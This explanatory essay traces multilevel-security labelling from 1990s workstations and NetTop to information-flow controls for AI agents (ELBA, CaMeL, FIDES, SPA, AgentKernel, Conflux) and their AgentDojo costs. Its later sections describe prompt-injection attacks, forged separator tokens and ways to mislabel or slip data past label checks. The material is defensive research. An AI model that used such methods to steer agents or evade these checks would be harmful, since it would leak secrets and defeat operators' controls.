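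Smith (2013), who had worked on the secure operating system LOCK and on the Standard Mail Guard, collected statistics on what high-assurance systems cost to develop and how many products went through government evaluation. In 2024, Tom Van Vleck, who had helped add multilevel security to the Multics time-sharing system, told Neumann that he had never used Multics with those features turned on. He suggested interviewing people who had, and named the staff of Canada's Department of National Defence.

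No published figure exists for how many analysts read the text in the Selection Manager's dialog and how many clicked through it. Sites' purchases and the changes vendors and designers made are better documented.

### Where the workstations went

GDSS, an Air Force command-and-control system, had deployed 350 to 400 compartmented mode workstations by September 1996, according to Nextgov. The Defense Message System, the Pentagon's secure email programme, had 57 in service and 50 about to go out. It had ordered 600 for that fiscal year and might order another 1,500 to 1,700 the year after. One interviewee estimated the potential market across the Defense Department at up to 10,000.

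The email programme's machines created the electronic credentials that identify employees on a network, rather than serving analysts. Their operators needed them to be hard to tamper with, but had little reason to paste text from a SECRET window into a CONFIDENTIAL one. Sales figures therefore overstate how much people used the cut-and-paste controls.

Other buyers also seem to have wanted the workstations more for their labels than for their windows. SRI was building a multilevel database called SeaView on a more rigorously designed operating system, and Neumann recalls that the project switched to a compartmented mode workstation when that operating system was not ready in time. In Britain, Wiseman and Whittaker wrote that the workstations had no general role as desktop machines but were useful underneath specialist software. Their prototype kept its labeled database on a Sun compartmented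 mode server, and their trial firewalls relied on the same kind of machine for most of their assurance.

They had two practical objections to putting the workstations on desks. Many ran variants of obsolete versions of Unix that did not support modern applications, and others were unfinished because the market was so small. The American buyers were also concerned about applications. GDSS was interested in the Santa Cruz Operation's product because it ran Windows 3.1 programs inside the secure window system better than rival products did, though Windows 3.1 was by then a generation old.

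### How Trusted Solaris lost its information labels

Trusted Solaris 2.5.1 had the full two-label design. Sun withdrew the information label in the next major release, Trusted Solaris 7. Everything still had a label of the form IL[SL], but the information part was fixed at ADMIN_LOW, which every other label dominates. Sun's transition guide, which Oracle now publishes, lists the consequences:

| | Trusted Solaris 2.5.1 | Trusted Solaris 7 |
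|---|---|---|
| Information label of a file or program | floats up as data flows in | always ADMIN_LOW |
| Label on a window | information and sensitivity labels | sensitivity label only, in brackets |
| A program sets an information label | the label changes, if the program has the privilege | nothing happens |
| Printed banner and body pages | information label | sensitivity label |
| Privileges for handling information labels | 14 | none |
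| Audit records of floating | yes | no, though the event numbers stay reserved |

Floating had needed 14 privileges. Files, messages between programs, network traffic and windows each had three, for raising an information label, lowering it, and preventing it from floating. Running programs had two, one to prevent floating and one to set the label outright. Sun had provided a way to switch floating off in all five, probably because some programs could not do their job with it on.

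An analyst might log in at TOP SECRET A B and write a draft from a CONFIDENTIAL A report and a SECRET B report. On the older release, her draft was labeled SECRET A B[TOP SECRET A B], and the printed copy could be labeled SECRET A B. On Trusted Solaris 7, both the draft and the printout were labeled [TOP SECRET A B]. She could avoid this by working in a SECRET A B workspace from the start, but then she had to guess the right label before choosing her sources, which information labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

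Existing files lost information too, because Trusted Solaris 7 treated any information label on a file from an older system as ADMIN_LOW. If a user brought over a finished report labeled CONFIDENTIAL A[TOP SECRET A B], the only label left would be TOP SECRET A B, and anyone who wanted to release the report would have to work out again that nothing above CONFIDENTIAL A had gone into it.

Markings such as NOFORN existed only in information labels, so they disappeared from the system's labels too. A site could still turn a marking into a compartment. Oracle's label guide for Trusted Solaris 8 allows 256 bits for compartments, twice what the DIA's manual had assumed, and the transition guide points administrators to new instructions for creating many compartments. But Woodward had criticized this workaround in his paper on security labels because it could not handle exceptions for individual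 readers. By release 8, most of the manuals had dropped the term "sensitivity label" because there was no other kind of label to distinguish it from. The encodings file still had a section for information labels, but the section had no effect.

Sun's guide gives no reason for any of this. Several explanations are plausible, and they could all be partly true.

Label creep is the obvious possible explanation. Users who saw harmless files pick up high labels every day would have learned to ignore the information label, which would have made it hard to justify. But there are no complaints from Sun's customers on record, so this explanation is inferred from how the rule works and from the experience of people who used other systems.

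Cost is a better supported explanation, though the evidence is only indirect. The same guide shows that Sun brought other parts of Trusted Solaris back into line with ordinary Solaris. Release 7 handled the security attributes of files much as Solaris 7 did, dropped some nonstandard interfaces, and adopted the standard limit of five failed logins instead of its own limit of three. Ordinary Solaris had nothing like floating labels, so Sun's engineers had to maintain separate code for them everywhere that data could move.

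The DIA, which had demanded information labels, had also stopped backing the workstation programme by 1996. That could explain why the labels were dropped, but a vendor can keep a feature long after its original sponsor leaves if other buyers want it.

The change also closed the signalling path through information labels, because every request for one now returned ADMIN_LOW. This was probably not the motive, because the evaluators had not asked vendors to remove such paths from machines of this grade.

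### Letting users set the labels

Sun kept the fixed label and abandoned the floating one. The British project did nearly the opposite in Purple Penelope, Wiseman and Whittaker's prototype on Windows NT. An application's label rose when it read a file, and a private file's label rose when the application wrote to it, much as on a compartmented mode workstation. But the user could lower the label whenever she liked by selecting some text, clicking on the marking in a stripe at the top of the screen, and picking a new one. No sensitivity label limited what she could do with her private files.

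Wiseman and Whittaker defended this by arguing that mandatory labels also leave the originator of information relying on other users' judgement. Mandatory labelling is meant to stop later users from lowering the label the originator set. But mandatory labels tend to become too high, so every site that uses them also provides a tool for lowering them. The tool cannot tell whether a document contains anyone else's secrets, so the originator has to trust whoever runs it, as under user-set labels. Wiseman and Whittaker thought the difference was that mandatory systems made honest corrections slow. On a compartmented mode workstation, a user could not lower the label of a document while editing it. She had to close it and relabel the file.

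The weak point of the British argument is its assumption that everybody has the downgrading tool. Trusted Solaris required an authorization for it, which a site could give to only two security officers. Mandatory labels would still restrict all the other users. The argument applies to sites where harmless documents pick up high labels so often that a couple of officers could not keep up, but Wiseman and Whittaker do not say how often that was. They write from experience that a regrading tool "invariably" accompanies mandatory labelling, but they give no counts.

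They also proposed letting users set labels only among people who could already be trusted with most of the material. Each network would run in system high or compartmented mode, so everyone on it would be cleared for its most sensitive data. A network with Secret data would have at most about 1,000 members, to keep need-to-know meaningful. It could connect only to networks whose users had clearances at most one level too low for its data. A mistaken label could then do only limited damage, and the user would still have to confirm each export.

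The prototype also had trouble when one program held several documents, because unmodified applications gave all their open documents the same label. The project used Microsoft Office's customization features to give each Word document its own label, and each field of an Access form could have one too. This made the labels more accurate but also made them depend on code running inside Word. Wiseman and Whittaker, who advocated the approach, called the prototype "remarkably successful" and said the approach was gaining favour in the Ministry of Defence. They gave no results from its users.

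### One computer for each label

Sites could also avoid the problem by giving each network its own system-high computer, with a switch that connects one keyboard, screen and mouse to whichever machine the user needs. Each computer runs ordinary software at one label, and nobody has to trust a window system to keep labels apart. The user loses the shared clipboard, so to move a sentence from one network to another she has to retype it or send it through a mail guard.

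A one-way link between the computers restores part of what the analyst lost. Epstein (1998), in *New Defence Computer Keeps Hackers Out and Secret*, replied to Paul McNabb's description of work at the Naval Research Laboratory, which copied databases onto separate systems and sent each transaction up to the higher ones. With such a link from a CONFIDENTIAL database to a SECRET one, an analyst on the SECRET network can search both sets of records in one place, and nothing she types travels back. TX's pasting rule had the same effect, but here the network enforces the one-way flow and the user doesn't request transfers.

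At the end of the 1990s the National Security Agency tried to put several of these computers inside one, in a project called NetTop. Robert Meushaw and Don Simard, who led the work, told its history in *NetTop Eight Years Later* (2008). In 1999 an advisory board had warned the agency that Windows PCs were taking over even its most sensitive work, while the highly assured, government-sponsored systems could not cope with the Internet. The board wanted a solution within a year. NetTop ran each network's copy of Windows in its own virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. VMware, a commercial product, supplied the virtual machines, which ran on top of the agency's own SELinux. Virtual machines were a 30-year-old mainframe technique for keeping old software running, according to Tech Trend Notes, the agency journal that introduced NetTop in 2000.

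Meushaw and Simard coined the term "multiple single level" for this arrangement, to stop people from confusing it with multilevel security. Each virtual machine held data at one label, and NetTop's user saw separate Windows desktops, each in its own window. Meushaw and Simard called the configuration they tested a virtual keyboard switch. Seven of the agency's evaluators attacked an early version for ten weeks, and fifteen trainees, some of whom expected to find enormous holes, spent another twelve weeks on it. Neither group found a flaw serious enough to stop the project.

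The agency's plan for a product then required the networks on one machine to be at adjacent levels, such as TOP SECRET and SECRET, and barred data from moving between them. The account gives no reason for the ban, but a shared clipboard would have raised every question the Selection Manager was built to answer. Cryptosmith warns more generally that where users can move data to a lower level, a malicious user could leak enormous amounts with a few keystrokes, and an innocent one could be tricked into releasing as much.

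After the attacks of September 2001, US Central Command ran the military response, and its staff needed to work on many coalition networks. It did not have the desk space or electrical power for all the computers, so it got a version of NetTop that could reach six networks at once, with two monitors and an interface that looked like ordinary Windows. According to Meushaw and Simard, users liked it but the support staff did not. There was no round-the-clock help at first. When one virtual machine crashed, an experienced operator pressed the reset button, as he always had, and restarted all the virtual machines.

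Users elsewhere did ask to move data, and their requests are some of the little first-hand evidence of what analysts wanted. One group regularly handled documents and emails that might contain malicious code. Its managers required it to take such files to a standalone computer, and the analysts spent so much time carrying files and cleaning up after infections that they could not get their work done. The NetTop team built them BoxTop, which had one virtual machine for normal work and another as a quarantine. A one-way link carried files into the quarantine, a special printing mechanism let the analysts get material out for their reports, and a button restored the quarantine to a clean state.

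In BoxTop the concern was damage from bad files, and the analysts needed to move whole files in and finished excerpts out. Nobody in Meushaw and Simard's account asks to paste a paragraph from a TOP SECRET window into a SECRET one. That may only reflect who was talking to them, because a customer with that need would have had little reason to choose a product that forbade it.

By 2008 several thousand NetTops were in daily use in the intelligence agencies, which the designers considered a disappointment. Approval for classified work had taken over three and a half years and covered only TOP SECRET and SECRET networks side by side. Karger (2005), in *Multi-Level Security Requirements for Hypervisors*, listed NetTop among several proposals for running multilevel systems on virtual machines and asked what users would need from such systems.

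### Separate zones, with the dialog kept

Sun also moved towards separation. In *The Year in Review*, Faden (2012) described Trusted Extensions, which came with Solaris 10, as a new architecture built on labeled zones. In the earlier Trusted Solaris, one set of system software had handled every label at once.

Sun's main selling point was compatibility. Oracle's product description, *Solaris Trusted Extensions Labeled Security for Absolute Protection*, promises that software suppliers need not requalify their programs to run them with labels, and that the system needs no separate kernel. Requalification and a separate kernel had both been burdens for Trusted Solaris. An ordinary program in a SECRET zone deals only with SECRET files and windows, so it does not have to handle several labels at once.

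Unlike the designers of NetTop, Sun kept cut-and-paste between labels, along with the Selection Manager, the authorizations and the confirmation dialog. It also kept logging the window system's security events, although Oracle's *Transition to the Solaris Trusted Extensions Release* reports that their audit classes were cut from six to four. Over the two redesigns, the company dropped software that tried to work out how sensitive data was, and still had a person decide whether to move it. This is the clearest judgment on these features in the product record, but it comes from one company, and a feature can survive for years without much use.

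The desktop got less attention over time. *History of Trusted Extensions Desktop*, from Dynamic Systems, a company that sells such systems, records two multilevel desktops in 2006, one inherited from Trusted Solaris and one based on GNOME, a common Linux desktop. Solaris 11 dropped the older one in 2011, and the GNOME one stayed largely unchanged through release 11.3.

On Linux, developers were still trying to get pasting between labels to work at all. In March 2007, after a couple of months of work on a multilevel version of Fedora, a common Linux distribution, Toth reported that terminal programs broke the methods of earlier selection managers. He had heard that other developers planned to repair cut-and-paste in X generally, and he wanted them to include a point where security software could intercept a transfer. Trusted Solaris already had this, and MITRE had built its prototype twenty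 years earlier, but nobody had written the programs on Linux with it in mind.

### Why so few sites bought multilevel systems

Steve Lipner led Digital's project to build a multilevel virtual machine system for its VAX computers, aimed at the highest grade of assurance, and cancelled it because too few customers wanted it. In a statement that Neumann printed, he attributes the decline of multilevel systems to the trouble they gave users and the falling price of PCs and network connections. One purpose of a multilevel computer was to spare each user a desk full of separate machines, but buying those machines became easier than putting up with the multilevel system's rules.

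Lipner's example of the problem comes from an early military trial of email. Someone who received a highly classified message and wanted to send a less classified reply had to take extra steps to declassify her answer, even if it said only that Tuesday was convenient. Designers could make these steps easier, but each such improvement added code to the trusted computing base. Private companies did not classify information as governments did, so no commercial market emerged to share the cost. Lipner was accounting for his own project, which may have biased his explanation, but he had also read the sales forecasts.

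Meushaw and Simard put more of the blame on the buyers' institutions. The agency had already tried to add strong security to commercial products with an encryption card called Fortezza, which failed on cost, convenience and compatibility, and they concluded that users would not pay extra for assurance. Inside the agency, security specialists resisted NetTop because they distrusted anything made from commercial parts, and contracting staff resisted it because they were used to large government development contracts and saw little value in patents and licences. The companies that sold NetTop earned most of their money from services to government customers, so they had no reason to lower its price. The agency itself bought few NetTop systems because it had outsourced its computer support on terms that NetTop did not fit.

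NetTop's history is a rough test of these explanations. It ran ordinary Windows programs at good speed and never asked its users for an authorization. If unfamiliar software and awkward rules had been the only obstacles, it should have spread quickly. It did not, so approval and purchasing must also have held it back. Software still mattered, because earlier attempts to run Microsoft programs on systems such as Trusted Solaris had been too slow and too hard to use, Meushaw and Simard write. Several thousand NetTops is also far more than the 350 to 400 workstations at GDSS in 1996, although the two figures are twelve years apart and the earlier one covers a single programme.

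Van Vleck blames the rules themselves, writing that multilevel security on a large shared computer was expensive, frustrating and ineffective. Staff at Dockmaster, the agency's Multics system, bent the model to suit their users. They changed the online discussion software so that people at higher labels could read any forum below them, and then created a special category that included all the others. Van Vleck thinks these changes probably broke the official rules. Dockmaster was a time-sharing system, not a workstation, but staff at a workstation site would have the same impulse.

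Steven Bellovin, who worked on network security at AT&T, tried in the late 1990s to protect some very sensitive company data with a multilevel system. He gave up because information had to move between levels in so many places. Each place needed a guard, and he had no assurance that the many people who would have to write the guards would get them right. He compares security to walls and doors, and thinks engineers build decent walls but do not know how to specify the doors. A security chief at one large company told him that its firewall had about 500 authorized connections through it and probably another 500 unauthorized ones.

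Multilevel systems still have defenders. Bell (2005), in *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model*, maintained that the security principles behind the model endure. Neumann calls the compartmented mode workstation a compromise and a sort of half-way measure, given the complexities of multilevel security. He attributes much of the earlier failure to incomplete requirements and to hardware that designers wrongly assumed nobody could subvert. He proposes starting again on a processor design called CHERI, which restricts what each piece of software can do with memory, and beginning with small systems in tightly controlled surroundings. Better hardware would make labels harder to defeat, but Lipner, Van Vleck and Bellovin complain about the work of moving information between labels, which better hardware would not reduce.

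## Labelling an agent's context window when its inputs have different labels

Lipner, Van Vleck and Bellovin all complained about the work of moving information between labels. When an AI agent reads both SECRET and CONFIDENTIAL files, the site has to do this work each time the agent writes something. It may therefore have to decide how to label the agent's output many times in one task, often with no user present.

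### Why every document affects the label of the output

A language model processes its context window as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It chooses each new token using a calculation called attention, which can draw on every earlier token. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) explains what this means for security. Agent software usually joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into a single sequence, and the model applies the same calculation to all of it. The markers that separate these parts are also tokens, so an attacker can type them into a document. The sequence contains no unforgeable record of where each token came from.

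Bhattarai and Vu are mainly concerned with hostile instructions, but their argument also applies to secrets. Suppose an agent opens a SECRET B report and then a CONFIDENTIAL memo, and writes a summary of the memo. The summary may depend on the report without containing a word of it, because the model may have left out a ship's name or put a certain date first because of the report. A reader could not tell this from the summary. The join of the labels of everything in the window is the lowest label that is sure to be high enough, except for aggregated facts, for which even the join can be too low.

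The model cannot work out the right label from the text alone. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, prove a version of this for permissions. They consider two runs in which the model receives the same text, written by an authorized person in one and by an attacker in the other. A fixed rule that uses only the text has to give the same answer both times, so it is wrong in one of them. The same holds for secrecy, as with the meeting date that was harmless if it came from a newspaper and sensitive if it came from an informant. Software outside the model therefore has to track the labels.

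This is the floating rule applied to the context window instead of the analyst's text editor. On the workstations, the floating label only informed people, and Sun eventually removed it. Several agent systems now use one to decide what the agent may do.

Enforcing a floating label on the context alone does not revive the eight-file attack, in which one program signalled to another by raising the labels of files, because that attack needs files whose labels float. People cleared for the context's earlier label may notice that the agent has stopped writing to them. This reveals nothing above their level, because the agent decided to open the higher document based on material they were already allowed to read.

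### Seven documents and seven summaries

Suppose an agent has to read seven documents and summarize each one in a log with the same label as the document, so that everyone allowed to read the document can also read its summary. The agent's context starts at CONFIDENTIAL, the lowest of the eight labels in the table, and the second document is labelled SECRET B.

| Step | Label of the document and its log | Context label after reading | Summary |
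|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CONFIDENTIAL | CONFIDENTIAL | written |
| 2 | SECRET B | SECRET B | written |
| 3 | CONFIDENTIAL | SECRET B | blocked |
| 4 | CONFIDENTIAL | SECRET B | blocked |
| 5 | CONFIDENTIAL A | SECRET A B | blocked |
| 6 | CONFIDENTIAL A | SECRET A B | blocked |
| 7 | SECRET B | SECRET A B | blocked |

The system blocks all five summaries that come after the second document. Without that document, the agent could have written the four in steps 3 to 6. The system would still block the summary in step 7, because by then the agent has read CONFIDENTIAL A material, and someone allowed to read the SECRET B log may lack approval for A.

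The order in which the agent reads the documents affects how many summaries the system blocks. If the agent reads the three CONFIDENTIAL documents first, then the two CONFIDENTIAL A documents, then the two SECRET B documents, the system blocks only the last two summaries. If it handles the SECRET B documents in a separate session with an empty context, the system blocks nothing. But then neither session can write a report on all seven documents, which would have to be labelled SECRET A B either way.

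### One floating label for the session

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, built a system called ELBA that can enforce a floating label on an agent. They wrote it in Haskell, a programming language in which a program's type states what kind of result it returns and also which outside effects it may have, such as writing files or using the network. ELBA works in three steps:

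1. The programmer gives the agent a prompt, a list of functions it may use, and the type that its program must have.
2. The model writes a Haskell program, and ELBA checks the type. If the check fails, ELBA returns the error to the model, which tries again.
3. If the check succeeds, ELBA runs the program.

The agent can reach the outside world only through the functions on its list. A program that tries to write directly to the disk has the wrong type, so it never runs. The listed functions use LIO, an existing Haskell library that keeps a "current label" for the running program. Every read raises this label to cover the new source. Before every write, LIO compares the current label with the destination's label and stops the program with an error if the write is not allowed.

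LIO's labels cover confidentiality (who may see the data) and integrity (which sources may have influenced it). In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an agent fetches a page from an untrusted website and then tries to send the user a message through a channel that requires trusted content. LIO blocks the message because the page may have influenced it.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language's type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call an agent, as long as every generated program passes the type check before it runs. The proof assumes nothing about which programs the model writes, so the guarantee does not depend on the model behaving well. The programmer must still write the whole application in the same language, and the labels and the functions for reading and writing must be correct. Zhou and colleagues rely on earlier proofs for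 the soundness of LIO itself.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also gives the context a floating label with confidentiality and integrity parts. According to Girrens and Wang's *SPA* (2026), FIDES combines the labels of everything the planning model has seen, then checks each tool call against the combined label and the labels of the call's arguments.

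According to Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, FIDES guarantees noninterference for integrity, which roughly means that untrusted data cannot affect actions that require trusted input. For confidentiality it guarantees only explicit secrecy, a weaker property that covers secrets the agent passes along but not what people can infer from the actions it chooses. Explicit secrecy leaves out flows like the one in Denning's one-line program, where an observer learns something because no copying took place.

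Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's own documents and email, has a simpler rule. According to Microsoft's documentation as of 2025, a chat shows the highest-priority label among the data used in it, and a new document made from several labeled files inherits the highest-priority label among them. The user can normally replace an inherited label.

The priorities form a single ranked list, so the rule takes a maximum rather than a join. The two give the same result if a company's labels run from "public" to "highly confidential", but not if the labels include compartments. If an administrator ranks SECRET B above SECRET A, text drawn from both gets the label SECRET B, and people without approval for A may be able to open it. An administrator could create a SECRET A B label, but the inheritance rule would select it only if one of the source files already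 had it.

### Reading restricted text out of the planner's sight

An agent can avoid raising its context label if the model that plans the work never sees the restricted text. Simon Willison described this "dual LLM" pattern in 2023 as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. A privileged model plans the work and uses tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. The privileged model never sees that text, and it handles the quarantined model's results through references, without reading them.

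CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), extends the pattern. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside data, and the quarantined model extracts whatever the program needs. Each value has attached "capabilities", which record where it came from and who may receive it. The interpreter that runs the program checks these records against a policy for each tool.

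Hostile text therefore cannot change which steps the program takes. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe the guarantee as control-flow integrity plus compliance with the tool policies. The guarantee depends on a trustworthy user request and a correct policy for every tool. Girrens and Wang point out that such policies can express rules that a comparison of labels cannot, but that security then depends on many separately written policies instead of one uniform rule.

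If a separate reader handles each of the seven documents, each reader sees only one label. The second reader's summary is SECRET B and the third reader's is CONFIDENTIAL, while the planner stays at CONFIDENTIAL throughout. The system can then allow all seven summaries. This design resembles TX, TRW's prototype with an ordinary window server for each label, because a small piece of trusted software keeps the labels apart and no untrusted part handles more than one.

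The drawback is that the planner cannot react to what the documents contain. If the SECRET B report mentions a newer version of the third document, the agent still summarizes the old one. If each document has its own model, no model can combine them either. To write a report that uses all seven, a model has to read all seven, or at least their summaries, and its output is SECRET A B.

ELBA relaxes the restriction on the reader. LIO's toLabeled function runs part of a program in isolation, lets that part's label rise, and returns the result sealed, without raising the main program's label. A subagent running inside it can use tools, as long as its own label permits each call. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a subagent reads untrusted data and drafts a direct message. The main agent cannot read the draft without raising its own label, but it can pass the draft to a sending function,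 which checks the label and the recipient.

### A label on each item

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between giving a whole session one label and labelling each item separately. It proposes a software layer between an agent and everything it uses, including models, tools and stored memory. In its example, a session contains a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an excerpt from a web page (untrusted and public). The join of the three labels is untrusted and secret, the worst value of each kind, and with one label for the session, every memory saved from it would get that label. Zou and colleagues call this approach sound but unusable, because every item ends up with the same label.

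AgentKernel labels each item separately when it saves something from a session to long-term memory:

1. It divides the session into segments whose sources are known.
2. It picks out candidate memories.
3. It determines which segments actually support each candidate.
4. It searches for the lowest label that still supports the candidate, within a set tolerance for lost usefulness.
5. It keeps several labels if none of the lowest ones dominates another.

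The preference stays trusted and public even though the email was in the same session. The guarantee is that an item's label dominates the labels of the segments it came from. This guarantee depends on the first and third steps, where an attacker can interfere. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that text written to blur the boundary between trusted and untrusted segments can cause an item to be labelled too low, and they call reliable segmentation an open research problem.

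Labelling an item by the segments that support it can also expose secrets, because a source can influence an item without supporting it. Suppose an agent has read a SECRET B report that a smuggler will use a certain port on Thursday, and it also has the port's public timetable. It saves the note "Thursday's timetable for the port is worth checking". The timetable fully supports the note, so a search for supporting segments could label it public. But the agent would not have picked that port or that day without the report. A session label would avoid this error because it covers everything the model read.

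The labels are only as reliable as the software that assigns them, as with an editor that labels each open document separately. If a language model decides which sources count toward a label, that model is part of the trusted computing base, even though it may have read hostile text.

Zou and colleagues accept the risk because AgentKernel has a second safeguard. Before a tool runs, the system fixes which files and network addresses it may use, and the operating system enforces the list even if the tool is malicious. This limits the damage from an agent that an attacker has taken over, but it offers less protection for a mislabeled secret. If the agent may send mail to a CONFIDENTIAL address, the list permits the message whatever its text contains. Zou and colleagues argue from the design that item labels are more usable, but do not measure by how much.

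### Labels that persist between requests

Long-running agents keep results from one request and use them in later ones. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent to save an invoice's details on Monday and to pay the invoice on Tuesday. If an attacker wrote the invoice, the account number does no harm on Monday but diverts the payment on Tuesday. A label that lasts only for one session would be gone by then.

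The SPA system stores every result with its label and a description that the planner wrote before any tool ran. When the planner handles a later request, it sees only the description. It writes a complete plan, and a checker calculates the label that each step would produce. SPA runs the plan only if every step passes. Any stored result that the plan uses keeps its original label. The planner gets one attempt, because if it could revise rejected plans, it might learn from the rejections how to get a bad one through.

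Combining inputs with different labels gives a value that is as confidential as the most confidential input and only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy one. If the inputs have labels (c₁, i₁) and (c₂, i₂), where c is confidentiality and i is integrity, the combined label is (c₁ ∨ c₂, i₁ ∧ i₂). Here ∨ is the join, which gives the lowest level at or above both, and ∧ gives the highest level at or below both.

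SPA also takes into account the conditions a step depends on when it labels that step. If a plan sends an email only when an exercise is off according to a SECRET B report, SPA labels every step under that condition at least SECRET B, even if the email's wording is harmless. This covers the hidden flow in Denning's example. In the final display to the user, by contrast, SPA blanks out only what the user may not see.

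SPA's guarantee depends on the user's request being trustworthy and on the site having set correct labels and a correct policy for each tool. Labels are also less precise because SPA checks the plan before any tool runs, so each tool needs a fixed minimum label for whatever it might return. If one file-reading tool fetches all seven documents, that minimum has to be SECRET A B, and SPA rejects the whole plan. To avoid this, the site would need a separate reading tool for each label. Workstation systems lost precision in the same way when they assumed that a program had read everything it was allowed to read.

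### A list of authors instead of a label

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose Conflux, which needs no labels. It records the principals (people or agents) who wrote the information in the agent's context, and allows an action only if all of them have permission to take it under the organization's existing access rules. For example, if Ava asks an agent to update a customer record using a report that Ben wrote, the agent may do so only if Ava and Ben are both allowed to update the record. If the agent has also read a web page by an outsider, Conflux blocks the update, whether or not the page contains hostile instructions.

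Conflux merges the authors into one list for the whole context. Each new author can only reduce what the agent may do, just as each new document can only raise a floating label. The loss again depends on reading order, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat as part of the defence. Suppose author A may take one action and author B another, and each action needs only its own author's document. If the agent reads both documents first, both actions fail. If it reads A's document, takes A's action, and then opens B's document, A's action succeeds but B's still fails, because A is on the list. For both to succeed, the agent must handle the documents in separate branches, each with its own list. No reading order helps if one action needs both documents.

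They prove that no action exceeds the authority of anyone who influenced it, under five assumptions:

- Every action goes through the check.
- The record of authors is complete and accurate.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
- The action that runs is the one that the system checked, under current permissions.
- The list of authors is known and not empty.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider the second assumption the most open to dispute. In their example, an attacker who runs a gateway writes no messages, but delivers one trusted person's message and holds back another's. The gateway influences the agent without appearing on the list. A person can also make the record wrong by copying an outsider's text into a document that lists only her as its author.

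The proof does not cover secrecy or the sending of messages. A list of authors records who wrote the information, not who may read it. An officer who wrote a SECRET B report may have permission to post on a CONFIDENTIAL noticeboard, so the rule about authors would let an agent that has read the report post there too. Conflux has separate visibility and consent checks meant to prevent this. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about how many tasks an agent can still finish, because their test runs only read data.

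### The cost in finished tasks

Researchers have tested ELBA, CaMeL and SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in four areas: email and files, Slack messages, travel, and banking. An agent succeeds if it does what the user asked, and an attack succeeds if text planted in a document or message makes the agent do something else. Zhou and colleagues ran ELBA and CaMeL on the 21 Slack tasks with four models. Girrens and Wang ran SPA with one small model on all 97 tasks, and again on a version that splits each task into several requests.

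| System and test | Tasks finished without label checks | Tasks finished with label checks | Share of finished tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBA, Slack tasks | 76% | 44% | 42% |
| CaMeL, Slack tasks | 73% | 24% | 67% |
| SPA, all tasks | 53% | 29% | 45% |
| SPA, tasks split into several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 44% |

The Slack figures combine the four models and come from runs without attacks. CaMeL's figures come from its competitors' tests. With only 21 tasks, the difference between the two systems is uncertain, and for at least one model its 95 percent confidence interval includes zero. The loss from the checks is much clearer because it appears in both systems and every model. Bhattarai and Vu proposed that a secure agent should lose less than 10 percent of its success rate, and none of these systems comes close to meeting that limit.

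The benefit of label checks is harder to see in the standard tests. Without them, all four models resisted every planted instruction in the Slack tests, and SPA let through only 0.4 percent of attacks. Adding the checks reduced that to zero, but the share of tasks finished fell by 24 percentage points. SPA's fixed plan had already stopped almost every attack, and the attacks may also have been too weak to test the labels.

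Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a much stronger attacker. Whenever a subagent received a planted instruction, they replaced its whole prompt with the attacker's text, so that it obeyed. This is the better test of the guarantee, since the labels are supposed to hold even when the model does whatever an attacker wants. Without label checks, 16–42 percent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the checks, none succeeded in 2,940 runs. The benchmark's scoring had flagged 29 runs as successful attacks, but Zhou and colleagues reviewed each one and found that the agent had only opened a fixed web address. Task completion fell from 67–76 percent without the checks to 40–48 percent with them.

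Girrens and Wang also measured separately how much hiding data and enforcing labels reduced SPA's task completion. With the label checks off, the planner finished 65.9 percent of the split tasks when it could see stored values and 62.5 percent when it saw only descriptions. Hiding the values lowered completion by about 3 points, and enforcing the labels lowered it by another 27. In the single-request test, the checker rejected about 53 percent of runs, usually because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. Many ordinary tasks require this, such as paying the amount stated on an invoice.

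### Where the comparison with the workstation holds and fails

A workstation separated its programs by label and let a cleared analyst combine the material, without putting a floating label on what she knew. An agent does the work of both the programs and the analyst. Its model reads sources at different labels and decides what to write, as the analyst did, but it is also software that nobody has vetted to her standard and that a hostile document may be able to steer, like the macro in Margolin's argument. The floating label blocks so much because the system has to apply the strict rule to the component that combines the sources.

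The Selection Manager could also identify the source window and exact text of every paste, which no agent system can fully do. A sentence that a model writes after reading seven documents has no source window. Designs that keep a low label on some output establish where it came from by limiting what the model reads, as CaMeL does, or try to reconstruct this afterward, as AgentKernel does. Limiting what the model reads gives the stronger guarantee. Reconstruction has to work on paraphrased text, which the Selection Manager did not have to do.

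An agent is easier to control than a person in another respect. A site cannot make an analyst forget a SECRET B report, but it can discard an agent's context and start again at CONFIDENTIAL. A single user can therefore have a separate agent for each label, with no access to what the others have read. This works only if no other record of the old material survives the restart. An agent with a shared memory carries that material into the new session, so the stored items need labels too, as in SPA.

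The measured drawbacks apply only loosely to classified work because they come mostly from defences against prompt injection, which aim to keep untrusted data from affecting important actions. With classified data, the worry is that secrets will reach people without approval to see them. The two rules restrict flow in opposite directions, since secrets may not flow to lower labels and untrusted data may not flow to trusted destinations. Trusted IRIX labels already covered both secrecy and integrity in the 1990s.

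How often each rule blocks an agent depends on what the agent reads. In the AgentDojo tasks, much of the data comes from outside and many useful actions need trusted input, so the integrity rule blocks often. The confidentiality rule would never block an agent that reads only SECRET B files and writes only to SECRET B destinations, but the agent with seven documents lost five of its seven summaries. A site that enforces both rules has to expect both kinds of loss. If an agent on a SECRET network reads a public web page and then a SECRET B report, it can write only to places that are approved for SECRET B and also accept untrusted text, and a typical site may have few such places.

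## Human approval when an agent moves data between labels

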